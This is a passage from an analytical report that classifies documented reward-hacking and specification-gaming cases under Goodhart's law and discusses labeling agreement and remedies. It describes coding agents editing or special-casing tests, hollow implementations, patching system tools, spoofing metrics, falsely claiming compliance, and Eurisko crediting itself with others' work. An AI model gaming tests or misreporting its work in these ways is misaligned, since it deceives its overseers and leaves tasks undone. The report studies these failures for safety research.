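A case from the catalogue falls near the same boundary. An agent was supposed to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. A bug in the environment let the agent keep the sensor active without contact by first pressing an object against it in a precise way. This is both a simulator exploit and a form of input tampering. The causal label seems slightly better, because the sensor kept giving a false reading after the contact ended. In the aircraft simulator, by contrast, a force that overflowed in one landing presumably did not affect how the simulator measured the next.

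Skalse and colleagues' argument depends on a different assumption, that the reward function can detect tampering and still affect the agent afterwards. Suppose the designer of Rocks and Diamonds adds a 10-point penalty for stepping on a switch. This works as long as the switches don't control the penalty. An agent that could rewrite the whole reward function could remove the penalty too. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about reward functions that take everything the agent has seen and done as input. Such a function could solve input tampering in principle, but it can't generally solve reward function tampering, because the original function no longer determines the agent's reward once another has replaced it.

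The choice also affects the Goodhart label. If the situation includes the positions of the switches, as in Skalse and colleagues' approach, a flipped switch is another unfamiliar situation in which the proxy is too high, so the case looks extremal. But the label "causal" is more useful to a designer, as the GenProg example shows. Adding more target files would have made the test more thorough, but the program could have deleted those too. Making the files read-only would have prevented the deletion.

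### Coding agents and their tests

Reward tampering used to be mostly a theoretical worry. Leike and colleagues called the existing examples somewhat contrived. Their example was a bug in Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which an agent could in theory use to raise its score. In a 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues still thought that agents were mostly incapable of serious tampering.

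Language-model agents that write software can tamper much more easily, because the tests that judge their work are often ordinary files. Wang and colleagues list test rewriting as a typical pattern of reward hacking in settings such as coding and tool use. They put it at the last of their four levels, together with reward tampering, exploits of logging systems and tricks with camera angles, because in each case the policy alters the medium through which people oversee it. Most cases at this level would count as causal Goodhart in this report, including the robot hand that hid an object from its judges.

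Some cheating on tests is tampering, but not all. Suppose a coding agent's program fails three of its ten tests, and the agent edits those three to expect whatever the program outputs. This is reward function tampering because the tests set the standard, as GenProg's target files did, and it falls under causal Goodhart.

The agent could instead make the program recognise the three test inputs and return the expected answers. The tests are then still intact, and the exploit is more like the empty list. Passing them was a good sign only for programs that treat the test inputs like any others, so the case is probably extremal. (Someone could also call it causal, because the right answers no longer depend on a working program, as with the copied homework.)

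A single rate of "cheating on tests" is hard to use for sorting if it combines editing the tests with recognising test inputs and special-casing them. Read-only tests would stop the edits but not the special-casing. A separate set of tests that the agent has never seen should expose both.

### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports a case in which the proxy was wrong from the start. The researchers were training a language model to continue texts in a style that human raters preferred when a change to their code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward.

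Training of this kind normally maximises

r − β × KL,

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the original model. If the sign of the whole expression flips, the model gains by moving away from ordinary language, and the likely result is gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two errors apparently cancelled for that term, so in effect the model maximised −r − β × KL. It continued to write natural language while looking for the lowest ratings.

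Raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, but the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

All four categories assume that the proxy was once a useful guide to the goal, which doesn't hold in this case. If the original reward tracked what the researchers wanted, the flipped one pointed the opposite way everywhere, so optimisation did not cause the mismatch. In the earlier regressional example, where the score is quality plus equally variable noise, flipping the score's sign and picking the higher-scoring of two designs lowers expected quality from 0 to −0.40. In an extremal case, a search that light would usually have improved the result.

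Someone who sorts examples by where the error arose could easily misclassify this one. The researchers had stated the right objective, but the code failed to implement it. Krakovna and Kumar associate that gap with tampering, and so with causal Goodhart, but the model did not interfere with its reward, so "bad proxy" is the better label. The usual remedies for Goodhart effects would help little here, since stopping earlier would only have made the model's output less obscene. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a more practical remedy, which is to let any rater halt the training, much as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop a production line.

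### When people want different things

Unlike the sign flip, Eurisko's fleets of stationary, defenceless ships were not a failure by everyone's standards. Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, presumably wanted to win the fleet-building game, and the program won it. The rules decided who won, so for him M equals G and there is no Goodhart effect.

The organisers may have wanted something else, such as fleets that would make sense in a real battle. If so, winning under the rules was their proxy, and Eurisko won without meeting their goal. The mechanism is probably extremal, because the rules may have worked well enough for the fleets that human players usually built. From the organisers' side, the case is also adversarial, because Lenat used his program to compete under their published rules.

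Manheim and Garrabrant's categories start from a regulator whose goal the proxy is supposed to serve. A catalogue entry can't be sorted if it doesn't say whose goal that was. The entry on the fleets can't be sorted for this reason, since it mentions only the loopholes in the rules.

Another Eurisko entry is much easier to classify. The program earned points by falsely entering its name as the author on high-value items. This is causal Goodhart through an intermediary, because authorship was supposed to link useful work to credit and the program changed the record without doing the work. It is also a simple case of input tampering if the points depended on the recorded name.

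Sometimes even one group of researchers has no settled goal. Ziegler and colleagues also trained language models to summarise online posts and news articles. The models trained from human comparisons alone, with the most labels, copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for posts and 98 per cent for news. Raters preferred the copied summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96 per cent of the time for posts and 84 per cent for news.

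Copying also made the summaries more truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries of posts and 30 of news articles, and found that 26 of the post summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only claims that the source supported. For the original language model, the figure was 6 out of 30 for both. The training worked well if the goal was an accurate summary, but it failed if the summaries were also supposed to use new wording.

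The researchers told the raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. They suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this was quick. They describe the result as a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the raters evaluated. On that view, it resembles the broken vase, where the reward also left out something the designer cared about, so the label would be extremal by model insufficiency. But this label relies on a goal that the researchers stated only after seeing the copying, and it is easy to make such a goal too strict in hindsight.

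### Networks that learned the order of the data

The catalogue describes neural networks that were meant to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but instead exploited the order in which the mushrooms appeared. According to Lehman and colleagues, the task was more than classification, because Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying how networks learn new things without forgetting old ones. They presented each object several times and rewarded or punished the network for eating it. They also randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, so that evolution could not build the answers in and each network had to learn them during its lifetime.

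Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had just been right. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

An invented example shows how badly the original test worked. Suppose there are two edible and two poisonous objects, and the network sees each of them five times. A perfect learner has to taste every object once, so it eats each poison once and gets 18 of 20 decisions right. A network that alternates between eating and not eating gets at least 19 right, since it can only be wrong about the first object. If the objects came in random order, the alternating network would get only about half right, while the learner would still get 18.

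None of the mechanisms fits this very well. The networks did not score highly by luck, so it isn't regressional. They did not change the order of the objects or the record of the score, so it isn't causal. It isn't extremal either, because every network faced the same alternating sequence from the beginning, and optimisation did not push them into it. It resembles an extremal case in that success would have been a good sign of learning if the order had been random.

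The simple models assume that a proxy value belongs to the option somebody is considering, such as a player's height or a design's speed. Here the score depends on both a network and a sequence of objects, and the fault was in the sequence. If nobody had used that sequence successfully before, "bad proxy" is the best label. If earlier experiments had used it with networks that could not remember their last reward, success would have required learning, and "extremal" would be defensible.

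In another catalogue entry with a similar flaw, an evolved image classifier used timing to detect where the images were stored on a hard drive, and their locations revealed the labels. The same doubt applies to the evolved radio's regime-change label, because the nearby computers were presumably there throughout the experiment. In all three cases, the search found an answer that the researchers' own set-up supplied by an unintended route.

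## Checking a set of labels and judging what they are worth

Someone who labels thousands of cases at once rarely has room to write down every assumption behind each label, as they could for a single case. A reader can still check the definitions, look for cases without a label, and ask whether a second person would have chosen the same labels. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) assigns exploits by coding agents to the four Goodhart categories, and its labels are good material for practising these checks.

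### Eleven types of exploit

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 runs in which a language-model agent passed a task's automatic tests without doing the task as intended. Each run has one or more of 11 exploit types. The most common, found in 2,243 runs, is the hollow implementation, a program that passes every test but contains no real logic.

Belenky and colleagues write that the 11 types map onto the four categories, but they label only four of the types, none of them as regressional.

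| Exploit type | Runs | Label from Belenky and colleagues | Mechanism by the earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation: passes with no real logic | 2,243 | Extremal | Extremal |
| Output spoofing: makes up the expected output | 1,071 | Extremal | Extremal or causal |
| Constraint loophole: follows the letter of the task but not its intent | 849 | Causal | Unclear without details |
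| Structural extraction: reads the test code or answer key | 529 | Adversarial | Causal |
| Binary hijacking: replaces or patches system tools | 428 | None | Causal |
| Algorithmic simplification: a trivial method happens to pass | 339 | None | Extremal or "bad proxy" |
| Mutable input tampering: changes shared state | 322 | None | Causal |
| Keyword gaming: adds dead code to satisfy a check | 312 | None | Extremal or causal |
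| Metric spoofing: manipulates timers, counters or scoring | 236 | None | Causal |
| Security downgrading: weakens security but reports compliance | 80 | None | Unclear without details |
| Deceptive rationalisation: presents the exploit as legitimate | 38 | None | Not a mechanism |

The last column relies on one-line descriptions, so individual runs may differ.

The four labelled types are the four most common and make up 73 per cent of all type assignments. But the unlabelled types include binary hijacking, input tampering and metric spoofing, which are probably the clearest causal cases in the dataset. An agent that replaces a system tool or changes a timer can alter the process that produces its score. Without these types, the only causal entry is the constraint loophole, whose description would fit almost any case of specification gaming.

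A run can also receive conflicting labels, because the types overlap. The 3,632 runs have 4,692 assignments across the four labelled types, so some runs must have at least two. For example, if an agent reads the answer key and then writes a program that just prints the answers, the run is both adversarial and extremal. Belenky and colleagues give no rule for choosing between the labels.

### Definitions that have changed

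Belenky and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant for the categories but define some of them differently. They define regressional Goodhart as a case where the proxy correlates with the goal on the training distribution, but the correlation weakens under optimisation. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, if the training distribution is treated as the ordinary region. Belenky and colleagues' definition still covers plain noise, but it no longer separates noise from a change of region.

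Belenky and colleagues' extremal category starts at the point where more optimisation makes the outcome worse. In an earlier example, the proxy was t, the true value was t − t²/100, and all past observations had t between 0 and 5. As t goes from 5 to 50, the true value rises but lags further behind the proxy, so the failure would be regressional under their definition. Above 50, the true value falls, so the failure would be extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant would call the failure extremal by model insufficiency on both sides of 50, which seems better for sorting because the designer made only one mistake.

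Such a threshold is also hard to find when the tests only report pass or fail, since a hollow program and a real one get the same score. The extremal label is still reasonable for hollow implementations, as it is for GenProg's empty list, because passing was a good sign only for programs that attempted the task.

Belenky and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart as an optimiser actively exploiting the gap between proxy and goal. A hollow implementation also exploits that gap, so the definition doesn't explain why only structural extraction gets the label. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* had criticised the original category as too broad, and this one is broader. Belenky and colleagues also give the example of a model that has learned from human ratings to be too agreeable. They describe the training signal as the adversary, although a training signal has no goal of its own.

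The sorting takes up only a few lines of a paper about detecting exploits. For future work, Belenky and colleagues suggest labelling every run and recording the flaw in its tests.

### Exploits on request

Bercovich and colleagues added an instruction to each prompt telling the agents to look for ways of passing the tests without solving the task as intended. They tried this on 1,860 tasks and confirmed that 331 were hackable.

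The runs are therefore good evidence that these tests can be exploited, but poor evidence of which exploits agents choose without being asked. The counts also depend on which models took part. In the final round, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42 per cent of its attempts despite the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 2 per cent and contributed the most exploits.

The instruction also complicates the labels. The researchers wanted exploits and got them, so for them there was no Goodhart effect. For the task writers, who presumably wanted working solutions, the case is adversarial, with the researchers as the second party, much as Lenat was when he used Eurisko against the organisers' rules. An agent that read the answer key may only have been following instructions, so we can't conclude from the run that it had a goal of its own.

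*RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark that combines examples of reward hacking from 11 public sources. It records whether each model hacked without an explicit instruction or because somebody deliberately elicited the hack. Anyone who sorts cases into Goodhart categories should record this too.

### Would a second rater agree?

A set of labels is more convincing if two people working separately arrive at the same ones. Before labeling, they need written definitions, including conventions for borderline cases, such as which population to imagine in the sampling test and what counts as the proxy when an agent tampers with its reward. Both should also start from the same notes on each case, or they may disagree about what happened instead of which category it belongs to. Each rater then picks one main mechanism per case without seeing the other's choice, and records separately whether an agent was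 involved.

The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because two raters who both use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) explains, it adjusts for the agreement one would expect from how often each rater uses each label. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

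where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 cases and agree on 66 of them. Each calls 60 per cent of the cases extremal, 20 per cent causal, 15 per cent "bad proxy" and 5 per cent regressional. If they had handed out these labels at random, both would have chosen "extremal" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of cases. The other labels would have matched in 4, 2.25 and 0.25 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 42.5 per cent, and

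κ = (0.66 − 0.425) / (1 − 0.425) ≈ 0.41.

The raters got about 41 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so their 66 per cent agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. The 41 per cent is also a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 25 to 57 per cent by a standard approximation. Using only the 62 entries in the copy of Krakovna's list, the interval would be about 20 to 61 per cent.

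The raters should then look at where they disagreed. Suppose 24 of the 34 disagreements were between extremal and causal. If they treat those two labels as one, agreement rises to 90 per cent, chance agreement to 66.5 per cent and kappa to about 0.70. Most of the disagreement is between those two labels, so the raters should rewrite those two definitions and test the new wording on fresh cases, since they will remember the old ones.

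Raw agreement would be misleadingly high for two raters who called nearly everything extremal. If each put 90 per cent of cases in that category and 5, 3 and 2 per cent in the other three, they would agree on 81 per cent of cases by chance. Raw agreement of 85 per cent would then give a kappa of only 0.19.

No published study appears to have measured agreement on the four Goodhart labels. The closest studies measured agreement on other questions. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a person and several language models judged whether an agent's written reasoning acknowledged a hack or concealed it. One model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the person on 87.3 per cent of 150 runs (kappa 0.70).

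*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports how often two language models agree on whether a run is reward hacking at all. In one of its tasks, both models found reward hacking in the same 41 runs, and the evidence in every case came from the record of the run rather than directly from the submitted code. Many catalogue entries describe little more than the finished product, and a rater who saw only that might have missed all 41.

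*Incident-Arena* (2026) is the closest, because its judges, also language models, sorted runs into categories. They agreed more about which runs were relatively suspicious than about which category a run belonged to. The paper cautions that such agreement is not evidence that any judge is more accurate. Two raters who both used Belenky and colleagues' definition of regressional Goodhart could have a high kappa and still mislabel many cases that are extremal by Manheim and Garrabrant's standard.

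Language models would make it easy to label thousands of runs, but an early experiment by Belenky and colleagues is discouraging. They hoped to get a taxonomy by grouping runs automatically and asking a language model to name the groups, but the names were artefacts of the naming prompt.

One person may label the same example differently at different times. The forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy: Agreement* discusses using agreement between people as a proxy for good reasoning. People tend to agree more with someone who has power, and the writer of a comment called *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* wonders which category this effect belongs in. The writer picked adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and went back to adversarial while still unsure.

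The example is easier to label with separate entries for the mechanism and the agent. Gaining power raises agreement without improving anybody's reasoning, so the mechanism is causal. The agent entry depends on whether people are flattering the powerful person on purpose.

Another commenter on the post defined regressional Goodhart differently, as a proxy that stops working as soon as anyone optimises it. Their example was an empty inbox, which is a decent sign that someone has dealt with their email until they set up a filter that deletes everything. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart. Since readers' definitions vary this much, a test of agreement should include a check that the raters used the written definitions. Each rater could also relabel some cases a few weeks later.

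### Does a label predict a remedy?

Belenky and colleagues say the taxonomy matters because each category implies a different mitigation, but they don't name the mitigations. Garrabrant had suggested some in 2017, including using a proxy that correlates better with the goal in regressional cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat and recommends Bayesian estimation, which means discounting each score by how noisy it is.

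Suppose quality averages zero, and one design scores 10 on a test whose noise has the same variance as quality. Its expected quality is 5. Another design scores 8 on a test with a third of that noise variance, so its expected quality is 6. The second design is the better choice despite its lower score.

For extremal cases, the usual advice is to limit the amount of optimisation. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* also lists inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind, and impact measures, which penalise side effects the reward leaves out. For causal cases, Garrabrant suggested choosing among existing options where possible, and Krakovna and Kumar proposed removing the incentive to tamper.

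These remedies suit some of the earlier cases better than others.

| Case | Category | Remedy the category suggests | Remedy that suits the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Extremal | Optimise less, or stay close to typical play | Imitate human players, or reward finishing |
| Twitching swimmers | Extremal | Search less hard | Calculate fast motion more accurately |
| Learned reward model | Regressional, then extremal | A less noisy proxy, then less optimisation | Stop early, or collect labels where the policy is heading |
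| Deleted target files | Causal | Cut the path from the program to its score | Make the files read-only |

The causal label is useful for the deleted files because a designer who looks for ways the program can affect its own score will soon find those files.

For the boat race, the extremal label helps only if the designer has already decided what typical play is. A quantiliser depends on the set of runs it picks from. Most of its picks will finish the race if the runs are human play, but it will circle half the time if they come from a half-trained agent that circles in half of its best runs. The simplest repair is to reward finishing, but that means choosing a better proxy, which is the remedy Garrabrant suggested for regressional cases.

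The label is even less useful for physics bugs, because a weaker search leaves the bug in place and also gives up good designs. It is more useful to ask whether a real copy of the design would still score well, because the designer then knows whether to repair the simulator or the score. The Doom simulator is an exception. Researchers added randomness to it to make its flaws harder to exploit, which resembles Krakovna and Kumar's suggestion of injecting uncertainty into the proxy.

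With reward models, the choice of Goodhart category can change what the designer should do. Answer length, an example from Gao and colleagues, can be a regressional or a causal problem. If it is regressional, more labels on ordinary answers should help. If it is causal, more such labels will only confirm that longer answers tend to be better, and the designer has to stop the reward model from using length directly. A designer who can't decide between the two could collect more labels, and whether this helped would be evidence about which category was right.

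Someone could test more generally whether the categories predict remedies. One person would label cases without knowing how the developers fixed them, and another would classify the fixes. The labels would have to predict the fixes better than a rule that ignores them, which might be difficult. Sims changed how he scored his creatures, Cheney's team changed the simulator, and the mushroom researchers randomised the order of the objects. Anyone who always guessed "repair the proxy" would be right about all three. (The fix that developers chose need not have been the best one, of course.)

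### Krakovna's second thoughts

In a later comment on *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna wrote that she had hoped readers would propose other ways to match the concepts. The low engagement persuaded her that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought.

She still endorsed the mapping and said that writing it had clarified the concepts for her. The parts she was unsure how to match usually involved the ideas that confused her most. For example, she first placed adversarial Goodhart between the stated objective and the one revealed by behaviour, then decided this didn't seem right.

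Other readers liked the post. One thought it was great when it came out and still did, another praised its diagrams, and a third hoped that frameworks like this would help researchers connect their work. None of them mentioned a system repaired or an error avoided because of the mapping, so their praise is only weak evidence that it is useful. Low engagement is also weak evidence against it, since people can use a scheme without commenting on it.

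Researchers often distinguish outer alignment, where the objective used in training matches what people want, from inner alignment, where the trained system pursues that objective. The third reader also matched outer alignment to the gap between the ideal and design specifications, and inner alignment to the gap between the design specification and behaviour. Krakovna agreed about inner alignment but had doubts about outer alignment, because tampering falls in the second gap and she would classify it as an outer alignment problem.

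### Other ways to sort the same cases

Some other schemes are easier to apply or point more directly to a fix. Wang and colleagues use four levels, based on which part of the system a policy exploits. These levels determine how to classify tampering regardless of one's view about causes, and the label shows which part needs protection.

The survey's levels also have unclear boundaries. It treats sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, as an exploit of surface features, but it describes a deeper form as "representation-level", which is also the name of the next level up. The twitching swimmers have no obvious place either. They exploited their environment, but the survey's environment level requires a change to something the researchers used to observe them, and the swimmers made no such change.

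*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards by type of error. A misweighted reward covers the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. A reward with an ontological error uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A reward with a scope error measures too little of the world. For example, monitoring traffic only on highways can push congestion onto local streets.

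One of their simulations illustrates an ontological error. A policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway, and the reward is average speed. Smaller models let the car merge, but larger ones stop it so that the other traffic doesn't have to slow down. For example, if the car merges, all 20 cars might travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 might travel at 25, which raises the average to 23.75, but the stopped car never arrives.

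Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards, and five of them led to a drop in the true reward: one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four with ontological errors, and the only one with a scope error. Nine rewards are too few to show which kind of error is most dangerous.

This scheme leads more directly to a repair than the Goodhart categories do, because the designer can change a weight, replace a measure or extend what it covers. But it requires knowing the true reward. Pan and colleagues knew the true reward because they had built the tasks, but catalogue entries rarely give it. The scheme also doesn't cover faults outside the reward. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in Riverraid, an Atari game, for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a simulator bug that halted the plane at the start while the simulation kept running.

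*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes forms of Goodhart's law by their consequences, much as Majka and El-Mhamdi do. Over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal in the weak form and harmful to it in the strong form. This distinction is the most relevant one for someone who only has to decide when to stop optimising, but it doesn't identify what to repair.

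A typology that Mateusz wrote up for the research organisation Convergence Analysis sorts cases by whether somebody misunderstood the structure of cause and effect (what affects what), the function (how it does so) or the randomness (how the chance element is distributed). The post treats causal Goodhart as an error of structure and extremal Goodhart as an error of function. It explains regressional Goodhart as an action that affects the measure directly as well as through the goal, and not, as one might expect, as an error of randomness. It treats adversarial Goodhart as a case where the environment has changed since the person learned about it.

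These distinctions could help a designer decide what to investigate. After an error of structure, they would look for influences they had missed, and after an error of function, they would collect data over a wider range. But the typology assumes that every Goodhart problem comes from a misunderstanding, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill builder can understand the wind perfectly well. It also doesn't settle the boat race, because OpenAI's account is compatible with both kinds of error. The designer made an error of structure if they overlooked that a boat could score without making progress, or an error of function if they knew this but misjudged how many points circling would earn.
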